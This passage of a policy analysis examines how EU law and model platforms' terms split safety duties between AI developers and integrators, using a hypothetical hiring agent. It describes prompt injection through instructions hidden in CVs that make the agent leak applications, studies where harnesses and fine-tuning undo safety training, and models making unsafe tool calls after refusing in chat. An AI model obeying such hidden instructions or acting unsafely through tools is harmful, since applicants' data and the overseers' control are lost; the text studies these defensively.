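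When a model's parameters are openly available, the integrator can test the model as often as it likes without the developer's permission and keep the same version for years, which a rented model does not allow. But the parameters don't include the developer's record of what went wrong during testing.

The act protects the developer's trade secrets under Article 53(1)(b) and Article 25(2). Article 25(5), the clause on trade secrets, refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, although paragraph 3 covers manufacturers of regulated products and contains no duty to share information. Lawmakers probably meant paragraph 4, on supplier agreements, since the act's recital on those agreements expects them not to compromise intellectual property or trade secrets. For now, a model developer can cite the recital to protect its secrets under a supplier agreement, and the integrator can reply that Article 25(5) does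 not mention paragraph 4.

Developers also have a safety reason for withholding some test results. A list of the phrases that most reliably make a model ignore its instructions would help an integrator build filters, but it would help an attacker just as much. A robot's stopping time, by contrast, would not help an attacker. Confidential disclosure is the obvious compromise, and Article 53(7) already provides for it. According to the introductory note in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, anyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential and secure. An integrator could then act on a warning about the model, but might not be free to pass it on to the employer who uses the agent.

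### A robot's papers beside a model's

Many developers also publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran on a new model and the results. An integrator can often learn more from it than from the documentation that Annex XII requires, though the developer decides what goes into it.

| What the integrator needs | Robot arm | Model documentation (Annex XII) | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements the part already meets | Listed in the declaration of incorporation | No item | Usually the developer's own policies, not legal requirements |
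| What it can be combined with | Assembly instructions describe the tools that may be fitted | Kinds of AI system it can go into | Sometimes, in general terms |
| Measured behaviour | Stopping times by load, speed and arm position | No item | Scores on tests that the developer chose |
| Known misuse and failures | Warnings of misuse that experience has shown | No item | Often, for the areas the developer studied |
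| How to recover from a fault | How to free a blockage safely | No item | Rarely |
| Replacement | Spare parts that affect safety | Versions and release date | Covers one version or family |
| Who answers for it | Signature under the maker's "sole responsibility" | No signed declaration | No signed declaration |

The most important difference is in the row on measured behaviour. Robot makers usually give stopping times at one third, two thirds and all of the maximum load, speed and reach, or 27 combinations for each joint they cover. The integrator picks a combination at least as demanding as the conditions in its own cell and puts that stopping time into the formula.

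A similar figure for a model would be useful. Suppose a developer reported that instructions hidden in documents succeeded in 2% of its test attempts, and that 50 applicants to one employer try the trick. If the same rate held for each attempt independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If told that there is a 64% chance of at least one attack succeeding, the integrator would know that it must restrict the email connector and cannot rely on the model to resist.

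A developer's report that its model obeys hidden instructions 2% of the time would be much less useful to an integrator than a robot arm's stopping time. An arm carrying a 12 kg box brakes in much the same way in every factory, but the rate at which a model obeys hidden instructions depends on the integrator's own prompt, the tools it connects, the format of the documents and the persistence of the attackers. Even with perfect disclosure, the integrator would mainly learn from a developer's figures which hazards to test for, and would still need to test the finished agent.

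A declaration of incorporation shows the integrator which safety requirements still have to be met. A model developer cannot make a comparable declaration because no agreed list of safety requirements exists for a bare model. The integrator therefore cannot tell from the documentation which safety work the developer has done and which remains.

### What the integrator must send back

Integrators find faults that suppliers missed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, requires them to report some of these faults to the supplier. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

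Under Article 13, a manufacturer that builds third-party components into its product, including free open-source ones, must exercise due diligence so that they do not compromise the product's security. The recitals suggest checking whether the component carries a CE mark, whether its maker issues regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, or running additional security tests. For the hiring agent's framework, the company could check the update history and vulnerability databases in an afternoon. Security tests would take longer, but they matter more when the framework can send mail.

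If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must report the vulnerability to whoever makes or maintains that component and address it in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with them. The framework's maintainers would therefore receive the report and any fix, although they owe the company no information.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that a customer installs and machines with a data connection, such as a palletising cell on the factory network. It mostly leaves out software that a company runs on its own servers and offers through a browser, such as many hiring tools. It is unclear whether a model that the integrator rents over the internet counts as a component. A high-risk AI system within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if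 it satisfies that act's conditions. The Digital Omnibus on AI repeats this rule in the AI Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires an integrator to tell the model developer about vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. These may include a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions, but the integrator has no duty under the Act to report that a model ranks women below equally qualified men, because no attacker is involved.

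The AI Act's incident reports do cover such discrimination, because a serious incident can be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as a death or a serious injury. An employer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the system's provider, which reports it to the market surveillance authority, in most cases within 15 days. Neither report has to reach the model developer, even if the model caused the problem and many other products use it.

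Developers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, and the code of practice includes incident reports and user feedback among the evidence they should collect. Integrators have no obligation to send this information, so developers have to look for it. In its Article 25(4) agreement, an integrator could promise to report faults in exchange for the developer's list of known failures. Both would gain, though the integrator might hesitate to give the developer written proof that its own product had discriminated.

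### What integrators receive in practice

No public study shows what developers send to integrators under Article 53. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the code because signatories need to share their documentation only with the AI Office and downstream companies, so outsiders cannot compare it. Researchers have measured what developers publish, which is what a small integrator is likely to read before choosing a model.

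The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale. The average fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly included companies, so it does not prove that each developer became more secretive. But those changes cannot explain such wide differences between companies. Because of these differences, how much an integrator can find out depends largely on which supplier it chooses.

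Integrators disclose little themselves. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al.) examined 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Some of these companies may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, but an employer choosing a hiring agent cannot tell which ones did.

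Information about a model also goes out of date. The code of practice requires signatories to revise their documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions of it for ten years after the model's release, but it does not commit them to notifying integrators of the change. Contracts and developers' own policies partly make up for this. In 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail.

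Sixty days would be a tight schedule for the hiring agent's maker. It would have to choose a replacement model, repeat its tests with paired CVs, rewrite prompts that no longer work, and decide whether the change is a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. A robot integrator rarely faces this problem, because an installed arm keeps working after its maker stops selling it.

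A model's behavior can change even when an integrator keeps to a fixed version. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different use, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Customers who had chosen a specific version still got worse answers. They could not have learned of the fault from the model's documentation, and an integrator could have noticed it only by continuing to test its own agent after the sale.

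## What model platforms' terms require of the companies that build on them

The AI Act will not require human oversight of the hiring agent until December 2027, but the agent's maker has probably already promised it. When the maker opened an account with a model platform, it accepted terms that set conditions for software that ranks job applicants. The model developer can enforce those terms by cutting off the product's access to the model.

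### The documents and their dates

A company that rents a model accepts several documents. For the Claude models, the main ones are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which covers matters such as payment and liability, and its *Usage Policy*, which covers what customers may do with a model. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, dates the commercial terms to 17 June 2025 and the usage policy to 12 November 2026.

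OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated a week earlier, add rules for particular products. Both supplement a general services agreement, whose current version ConductAtlas dates to 1 January 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) have applied since 23 March 2026, on top of the company's general terms.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, companies that rent Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud must also follow the cloud company's policies, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for the cloud platform. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to these companies.

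### Banned uses

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models for weapons, fraud or malicious hacking. Other bans affect ordinary products and are easier to miss. OpenAI forbids evaluating people "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and gives profiling as an example.

OpenAI accepts automation in employment if a human reviews it, so it can't intend to ban hiring agents altogether, though a literal reading might suggest a ban because scoring applicants on their suitability is itself profiling under the AI Act. The boundary probably lies between what applicants have done and what sort of people they seem to be. The hiring agent could compare qualifications and experience, but its maker would be taking a risk if it asked the model to judge from a cover letter whether someone is conscientious.

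Anthropic also forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI has a similar ban for workplaces. A feature that scores enthusiasm in recorded interviews would break Anthropic's rule and perhaps OpenAI's.

Google bars customers from using the Gemini service in an application that is "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18", a restriction that a recruitment company could easily overlook. An agent that emails applicants for weekend shop jobs will write to some sixteen-year-olds. It is debatable whether answering an email counts as accessing the application, so the integrator would want to settle that with Google before selling the agent to a supermarket chain.

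Developers' policies often differ. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman warned that this variety could fragment the supply chain, since a product that one developer permits may break another's rules.

### Conditions for ranking people

Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", which is almost exactly the hiring agent's job. When anyone uses Claude for these, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and someone must clearly tell the applicant that AI produced it.

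These conditions may not have covered the hiring agent until recently. In 2025, Anthropic explained that its high-risk requirements applied when outputs were consumer-facing, "and not for business to business interactions". An agent that gives a ranking to an employer's recruiter was arguably a business-to-business use. The November 2026 policy applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. ConductAtlas had archived the new wording by 21 October, so an attentive customer had at least three weeks to add a review step and a notice to applicants.

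OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and lists employment among those areas. Its usage policies do not specify what the reviewer must know, and they do not require anyone to tell applicants about the AI. Google also requires human supervision when customers automate consequential employment decisions, according to ConductAtlas.

An integrator can build an approval screen but cannot make a recruiter read the CVs. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes spends two seconds on each, which is hardly a meaningful review. The integrator could spot this in its logs and, for example, limit how many rejections one person can approve at a time.

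Anthropic's review and notice conditions do not apply to summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation. A tool that only summarizes CVs for a recruiter is therefore exempt, although a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification can be as harmful as a low ranking.

### Filters, tests and reports

Suppliers build filters into their services and forbid customers from bypassing them. Google makes customers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and may review applications that use less restrictive ones. It also forbids customers from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation, so the hiring agent's maker would not be allowed to write a script that automatically approves the model's requests to send emails.

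These rules can get in the way of a risk assessment. A robot integrator can measure how quickly an arm stops without asking anyone, but a company testing an AI agent may need permission from its model supplier. The obvious way to test whether the hiring agent obeys instructions hidden in a CV is to hide some and see what happens, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic requires customers to get authorisation before using prompt injection to bypass a model's guardrails, and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". Neither company seems likely to cut off a customer for carefully testing its own product, and OpenAI expressly allows model evaluation and product development. But the agent's maker would be wise to get written permission before sending thousands of simulated attacks through an account that the supplier monitors for attacks.

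The integrator also has to pass the rules on to its own customers. Anthropic's terms require the integrator's users to follow the usage policy too, and require the integrator to warn them that factual statements in the output may be wrong. A May 2025 OpenAI services agreement made integrators responsible for everything people do through their applications. If one employer tells the hiring agent to score applicants' personalities, the integrator is responsible. Its best protection is to copy the suppliers' rules into its own contracts and, where it can, build the agent to refuse such requests.

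Customers have few duties to report problems. Anthropic expects them to answer reasonable requests for information about their use of the service, and to report a compromised account. It invites reports of biased or harmful output but doesn't require them.

Anthropic has wider rights to look at what customers send. For models it designates as "Covered Models", it may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it has agreed with a customer not to retain them. An integrator that has promised employers that no CV will remain on a supplier's servers would have to avoid those models or withdraw the promise.

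### Agents and machines

Suppliers have begun to write separate rules for agents, which mostly assign responsibility for what an agent does. Google makes customers "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service". Anthropic makes users responsible for making sure their agents follow its policy, including when the agents act through tools and connected systems. OpenAI requires users of its own agentic features to provide clear instructions and limits, and "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its existing restrictions, including a ban on high-risk activities, to AI agents in October 2026.

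OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) apply to companies that connect their software to its services. But OpenAI warns users that it has not verified third-party apps and that they use them at their own risk. Anthropic likewise takes no responsibility for features that third parties offer through its service. If a model and an email connector each work as designed but together leak job applications, the integrator is unlikely to succeed in a claim against the model's supplier.

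Anthropic's rules for physical equipment come closest to machinery safety. They apply when hardware that could injure someone acts on a model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to the model fails. The equipment itself, or a controller "independent of model output", must enforce any limits on speed, force or reach.

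These rules would apply if the palletising cell's integrator let Claude choose where each box goes and sent the positions straight to the arm. The integrator would have to leave the speed limits and the light curtain's stop function in the safety controls, where ISO's standards already put them. Anthropic adds that its requirements do not replace machinery law.

Google warns customers who use its robotics models that it has not tested the models with every make of hardware and that they use them entirely at their own risk. It also forbids safety-critical uses, including work in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A palletising arm can crush a worker, so Google seems to rule out palletising, which Anthropic allows under conditions.

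### One hiring agent, two suppliers

For the hiring agent, the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic makes a practical difference.

| Step or feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants by qualifications | Human review of high-stakes actions | Review by a qualified person who can change the result |
| Telling applicants about the AI | No specific rule in the usage policies | Required, both for the recommendation and when the agent writes to them |
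| Scoring applicants' personalities | Apparently banned | Human review and notice; no scoring of trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent |
| Inviting someone to an interview automatically | Human review if the step materially affects the person's interests | Human review, because the exception for favourable decisions does not cover jobs |
| Training the firm's own model on the rankings | Banned if the model is meant as a substitute for OpenAI's | Banned without Anthropic's authorisation |

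The firm might use OpenAI's model for ranking and keep Claude as a backup for outages. Most of these rules don't contradict each other, so the simplest course is to apply the stricter one to every applicant. Otherwise, whether applicants are told about the AI would depend on which model handled their application.

The training rules can obstruct a firm that wants to replace its rented OpenAI and Anthropic models with a downloaded one, fine-tuned on past applications. The quickest way to prepare the training examples is to have a strong model label them. OpenAI forbids customers to use its output as labels, scores or rankings for this purpose, and Anthropic requires prior authorisation. OpenAI lets the firm compare models but not use the results later to train a substitute.

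OpenAI justifies the rule partly on safety grounds, arguing that training on a model's output can transfer its capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI from competition and makes it harder for the hiring agent's maker to stop renting models.

### What the integrator gets in return

Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and promises little beyond its authority to enter into the contract. OpenAI went slightly further in its May 2025 agreement, warranting that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. Both promises cover far less than the declaration of incorporation that accompanies a robot arm.

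Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's terms, neither side can claim lost profits from the other, and liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, even for negligence. OpenAI's current agreement also caps liability at twelve months of payments, according to ConductAtlas.

Imagine that the hiring agent's maker pays $3,000 a month for its model and has promised each of 40 employers up to $50,000 if the product fails. A fault in the model that harmed all 40 could cost the firm

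40 × $50,000 = $2,000,000

The most it could recover from the supplier would be

12 × $3,000 = $36,000

That is less than 2% of the loss. The firm might recover nothing, because the supplier could argue that the payments are indirect losses, or that it made no promise about how well the model would rank people. For trial versions of its services, Anthropic limits liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less.

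The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify customers against claims that a model or its output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. OpenAI's indemnity for output does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the filters and safety features provided, modified the output, or combined it with other companies' products. Read literally, the last exclusion leaves most integrators with very little protection for output, because they combine models with other companies' products.

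Anthropic's version is more favorable to integrators because it excludes a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. Google Cloud covers named services, and in some cases only generally available versions of its models.

None of this helps much with the hiring agent, because a rejected applicant is more likely to sue over discrimination than over copyright. The promises that customers make to suppliers are broader. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to cover third-party claims related to their own applications. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI, the integrator might have to pay for OpenAI's defence, and the limit on liability would not apply. Anthropic requires customers to cover claims related to the data they put in, which would include the CVs, and to uses that break its rules. Customers don't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from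 Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law.

Integrators also get some warning of changes. Anthropic's new commercial terms take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if the law has changed, and it emails customers about updates. OpenAI notifies customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. That is too little time to repeat the paired-CV tests on another supplier's model. An update that makes the model rank people slightly differently may not count as a reduction, so OpenAI might not tell the integrator about the change that matters most to applicants.

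### How suppliers enforce their rules

OpenAI used to check applications before they reached the public. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it replaced the requirement to register applications with monitoring. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company has brought back approval for one group, "model-access intermediaries", which give others direct access to its models. An integrator that only builds a model into its product, as the hiring agent's maker does, needs no approval.

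Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its service, suspend it or close the account. It can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and it is not liable for the consequences. One employer's misuse could therefore stop the hiring agent for the other 39. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI said it might first ask the customer to suspend the offending user. OpenAI also lets customers appeal enforcement decisions.

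A supplier can react within minutes to what it sees on its own servers, such as a user asking the model to write phishing emails. It is unlikely to notice a recruiter approving rejections without reading them, because that happens on the employer's screen.

The developer of a downloaded model cannot see how it is used. Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models incorporates a use policy and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims, but Meta has no account to suspend if a user breaks the terms. The policy also withholds rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from companies based in the EU. All Llama 4 models are multimodal, so an EU-based maker of hiring software would need a different model.

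A market surveillance authority works more slowly than a supplier but, unlike a supplier, it can demand the technical documentation, order a product off the market and impose fines. Its job is to protect the public, whereas a supplier loses a paying customer when it closes an account. Anthropic can ask only for information that helps it check compliance with its own policy, and it has no right to inspect the integrator's tests.

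Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms provide compensation for people affected by products built on their models. An applicant whom the hiring agent rejected unfairly could report the product to the model developer, which might suspend it, but the applicant would still not have the job. Any claim for damages would have to rest on general law, which contracts between companies cannot always exclude.

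Even so, platform terms currently go further than the AI Act in some respects. In December 2026, Anthropic's customers must arrange human review of rankings, a year before the act requires oversight. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions also covers financial activities, so an agent that pays a company's invoices may need human review, even though the act barely regulates such agents.

### Why suppliers write the terms this way

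Suppliers have good reason to leave much of the work to integrators because, like the maker of a robot arm, they cannot foresee every use. A developer that earns $36,000 a year from the hiring agent's maker would also struggle to insure itself against discrimination claims over decisions it never sees. If it had to accept that risk, it would probably charge more or refuse to serve recruitment companies. OpenAI presents its rules as part of a wider safety system and warns customers that the rules do not replace legal or professional duties. Google Cloud described its early indemnities as a way to give customers confidence, and applied them automatically so that nobody had to renegotiate a contract.

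This argument justifies giving the integrator the duties that depend on how the model is used, but it doesn't explain why a supplier should promise so little about the model itself. Only the developer knows how it trained the model and which faults its tests found, yet an integrator harmed by such a fault can usually recover no more than a year's fees.

In *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), Lilian Edwards and colleagues compared providers' terms in early 2023 and concluded that the providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their models generate the content. Klyman complained that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and seldom disclose how they enforce their policies. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic has ever suspended a hiring product for skipping human review.

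Large customers have more room to negotiate. OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to its usage policies, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with some governments. A five-person hiring start-up will normally have to accept the published terms.

### Contracts between integrators and their customers

Many integrators build a system for one customer on that customer's computer network, much as robot integrators work on a customer's premises, rather than selling a finished product under their own name. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers contracts for this work and assumes that the customer rents the model directly and gives the integrator access. The customer then accepts the supplier's terms itself, including the duties to review and disclose, and the integrator may have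 no contract with the model developer.

Mayer Brown suggests that responsibility should depend on control. If the customer insists on a certain model against the integrator's advice, the integrator will want to be excused for any resulting faults. If the integrator picks the tools, configures the agents and designs the workflow, the customer will expect it to take responsibility for the whole system. Integrators often try to avoid this by describing their choices as recommendations that the customer accepted.

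The principle is hard to apply when several causes combine. A hiring agent might reject good applicants because the employer's job descriptions were out of date, the integrator's prompt gave them too much weight and the developer had just updated the model. Mayer Brown therefore advises the parties to list in advance what the integrator depends on, such as access to data and timely decisions from the customer. An integrator that misses a target because the customer failed to provide one of these would have to report the failure promptly, limit the damage and show that the failure caused the problem.

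The payment terms also affect who bears the risk. Under an "assist" contract, the customer pays for the integrator's time and directs the work, and the integrator promises no particular result. Under a "deliver" contract, the integrator promises a defined result for a fixed price and charges extra for the risk. Under other contracts, the two parties share the savings or the overruns. Mayer Brown considers "assist" contracts suitable for early design work, when nobody yet knows what to build. A robot integrator would be setting the limits of the cell at that stage, so a customer who hires help on these terms needs to make sure that somebody is responsible for the risk assessment.

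Because an agent can respond differently to the same input, Mayer Brown recommends acceptance tests that measure performance statistically over an agreed set of cases. Simple arithmetic shows why a few successful trials are not enough. An agent that obeys 2% of hidden instructions would get through 20 independent attempts without a failure about two times in three:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

With 150 attempts, the chance that such an agent passes without a failure falls to about 5%:

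0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The contract should also cover what happens after the tests. Mayer Brown advises the parties to agree on a joint procedure for changing models, prompts and the agent's permissions, and to decide who may suspend the agent or return it to an earlier version. The customer should have access to logs of what the agent did and which model version it used, including for a period after the contract ends. For the hiring agent, those logs could show whether a recruiter changed any of its rankings before the rejections went out.

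Financial liability is the hardest part to settle. Integration contracts usually cap liability in proportion to the integrator's fees, which may be much smaller than the harm a fast-moving agent can do. Mayer Brown calls the indemnities from AI suppliers "typically narrow and heavily conditioned", and advises the parties to decide who will absorb or insure the uncovered losses. Neither side can estimate the risk well, so the argument over liability may determine the structure of the whole deal.

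The AI Act will often not settle these questions if the parties leave them open. When several firms build an invoice-paying agent together, the contract may be the only document that makes anyone responsible for checking the whole system.

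## How far an integrator can find and control a model's hazards

A contract can make the hiring agent's maker responsible for checking the whole product, but the maker can change only the parts it controls. It wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools, but it did not train the model and cannot stop the model's developer from retiring it and offering another.

### What the integrator can reach

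| Part of the hiring agent | Who decides it | What the integrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Integrator | Rewrite them at any time |
| Tools and permissions | Integrator, within what each connector allows | Remove or narrow them |
| CVs and job descriptions | Applicants and employer | Filter them, or show the model only parts of them |
| Extra filters and checks | Integrator | Add, test and tighten them |
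| Human approval | Integrator builds the screen, employer supplies the people | Require it, and watch for careless approvals |
| Logs | Integrator | Decide what to record |
| The model's parameters and training | Developer | Fine-tune if the developer allows it, or choose another model |
| The supplier's own filters | Developer or cloud host | Change a few settings |
| New versions of the model | Developer | Stay on a fixed version until it is retired |

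The controls in the upper rows differ in how reliably they constrain the model. Instructions are text that the model interprets, so an instruction never to forward applications works only as long as the model follows it. Permissions are ordinary code. If the connector has no forwarding function, the model cannot forward anything, whatever instructions a CV contains.

An integrator can also adapt the model to varying degrees. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the methods from light to heavy. An integrator can write prompts, change settings such as the randomness of the answers, connect the model to a company's documents, or fine-tune it. The heaviest method is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The lighter methods don't change the model's parameters, so any hazards that training put there remain.

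Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the base model with standard benchmarks and the integrator to test the adapted model in its intended setting. They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model. If a company's fine-tuned hiring model rejects a good candidate, the company can give the same CV to the base model and see whether fine-tuning caused the mistake. This is easy with a downloaded model, but with a rented one it is possible only until the developer retires the base model.

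Some products have two integrators, one building on the other's system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses make their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot picks the model automatically, always one of OpenAI's. Its customers, who can't inspect the model, decide what the agent does and whether a person has to approve its actions, so HubSpot can't foresee every use.

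### Trying the fixed order on the hiring agent

Under ISO 12100, a machine builder tries safer design first, then safeguards, then information for users. Safer design can greatly reduce one of the hiring agent's hazards, the hidden instruction that makes it leak other people's applications. The company can split the work into two steps. The first reads a CV without access to any tools and returns a short form listing qualifications and years of experience. The second, which never sees the CV, fills in a standard letter and sends it only to the address on that applicant's file. Even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction, it could not send anyone else's data anywhere. This makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer answer an applicant's unusual question, just as a fence can make a machine less convenient to use.

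An unfair ranking is harder to control, because the ranking is what the customer is buying. The company could have the model extract facts from each CV and leave the scoring to a formula that the employer approves. This would leave less to the model's judgement, but the model could still pick up "led a team" in one CV and miss the equivalent phrase in another. Employers also pay for the agent because it reads applications better than a formula can. Beyond limiting the model to extraction, the only safer design is not to rank people. The palletising cell's integrator could not improve the arm's brakes either, but it could compensate by moving the light curtain further away, and the company has no equivalent safeguard for a ranking.

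Safeguards can greatly reduce a model's hazards. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested one that an integrator could add without any training. It makes the model reason about safety before it acts and gives it an explicit way to refuse. Without the safeguard, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a set of malicious requests for agents. With it, both refused more than 90% of them and still completed 93% and 99% of legitimate tasks on another benchmark. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. Both models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

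The few harmful tasks the model completed were probably ones it did not recognise as harmful. Unfair ranking is a harm of this kind. A request to rank forty warehouse workers does not look malicious, so a model that undervalues workers who took career breaks is unlikely to refuse it. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

Human review doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on recruiters reading the CVs. The last step, information, depends on that too. The company could warn employers that the agent tends to rank people with career breaks too low, but recruiters could correct for that only by reading the applications themselves, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

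The order of controls therefore works for what the agent does, but much less well for what the model judges. If a harm requires an action, the integrator can remove the agent's ability to take it. When the judgement itself is the harm, the integrator has few design options and must rely on checks by a model or by a person who may be tired.

### The same model alone and inside an agent

Developers mostly publish safety results for the model on its own. Several experiments have found large differences between those results and the model's behavior when it has tools.

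*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, sometimes in chat and sometimes with a tool that could carry out the request. Models that declined an unsafe request in text often still made the tool call. In some conditions, this happened with as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat, and a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal eliminated only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models. An integrator that rents a model could not try this repair because it has no access to the model's internals.

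The software around a model, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, matters too. In the hiring agent it consists of the open-source framework and everything the company added to it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone and inside two chemistry agents, using an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request:

| GPT-5.5 under the same attack | Explicit refusals | Successful attacks |
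|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 2% |
| Inside ChemToolAgent | 6% | 60% |
| Inside CACTUS | 8% | 60% |

These figures come from one evaluation of 50 requests, without repeats, so the exact percentages could change, but the difference between 2% and 60% is too big to be chance. The safety training was the same in all three rows, and the harness undid most of its effect.

Counting refusals can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model can fail to help without explicitly refusing. In the same study, the base version of GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused only 46% of direct harmful requests, yet just 2.7% of those requests succeeded.

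A harness can also make a model safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who raised safety by 79.4% by automatically searching for arrangements of cooperating agents. The paper's own experiment gave six models largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. Each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so the experiment measured the effect of each scaffold as a whole, not of its individual parts. An integrator therefore can't look up how adding a planning step affects safety and has to test the step in its own agent.

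*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agents over several turns of conversation, concludes that safety is a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. This also applies to the robot cell. The hiring agent's maker is the first company to have the model, harness and environment together, except for the employer's own mailboxes and habits.

### Fine-tuning and new versions

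An integrator that fine-tunes a model can damage its safety training without meaning to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the share of requests it fulfilled from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. These models are several generations old, and developers have since added checks to their fine-tuning services.

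The content of training examples can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained insecure code without saying so. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

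Training a model on a company's old hiring decisions will not necessarily have a similar effect. But the company cannot be sure that the training changed only how the model reads CVs, so it would have to repeat its tests for leaks and hidden instructions as well as for bias.

A new version from the developer can change behaviour just as much, and the integrator doesn't choose when it comes. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran models as agents through automatically generated multi-turn scenarios and averaged the verdicts of four AI judges. Newer versions behaved more safely in some model families, though the size of the improvement varied, and five models in the middle of the ranking still behaved unsafely about half the time. An integrator can reasonably hope that an update will be safer, but it still has to retest.

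### Parts that different companies set

A finished agent contains settings from several companies. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 IASEAI conference paper, describe a hypothetical counselling chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service reads the combined text and classifies it as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the system files a formal report about a moment of stress, although each part handled its input as its maker intended.

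Neumann and Singh argue that ordinary testing misses such chains. Evaluators test the foundation model, vary one component while leaving the rest alone, or judge the whole application from outside. Testing from outside can show that something went wrong, but often not why. Using an openly available model doesn't solve this, because the services around it may still be closed. The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how common these chains are. For the hiring agent, a plausible chain would start with an employer's job description that asks for "energetic" candidates, which the model might read as a preference for young people.

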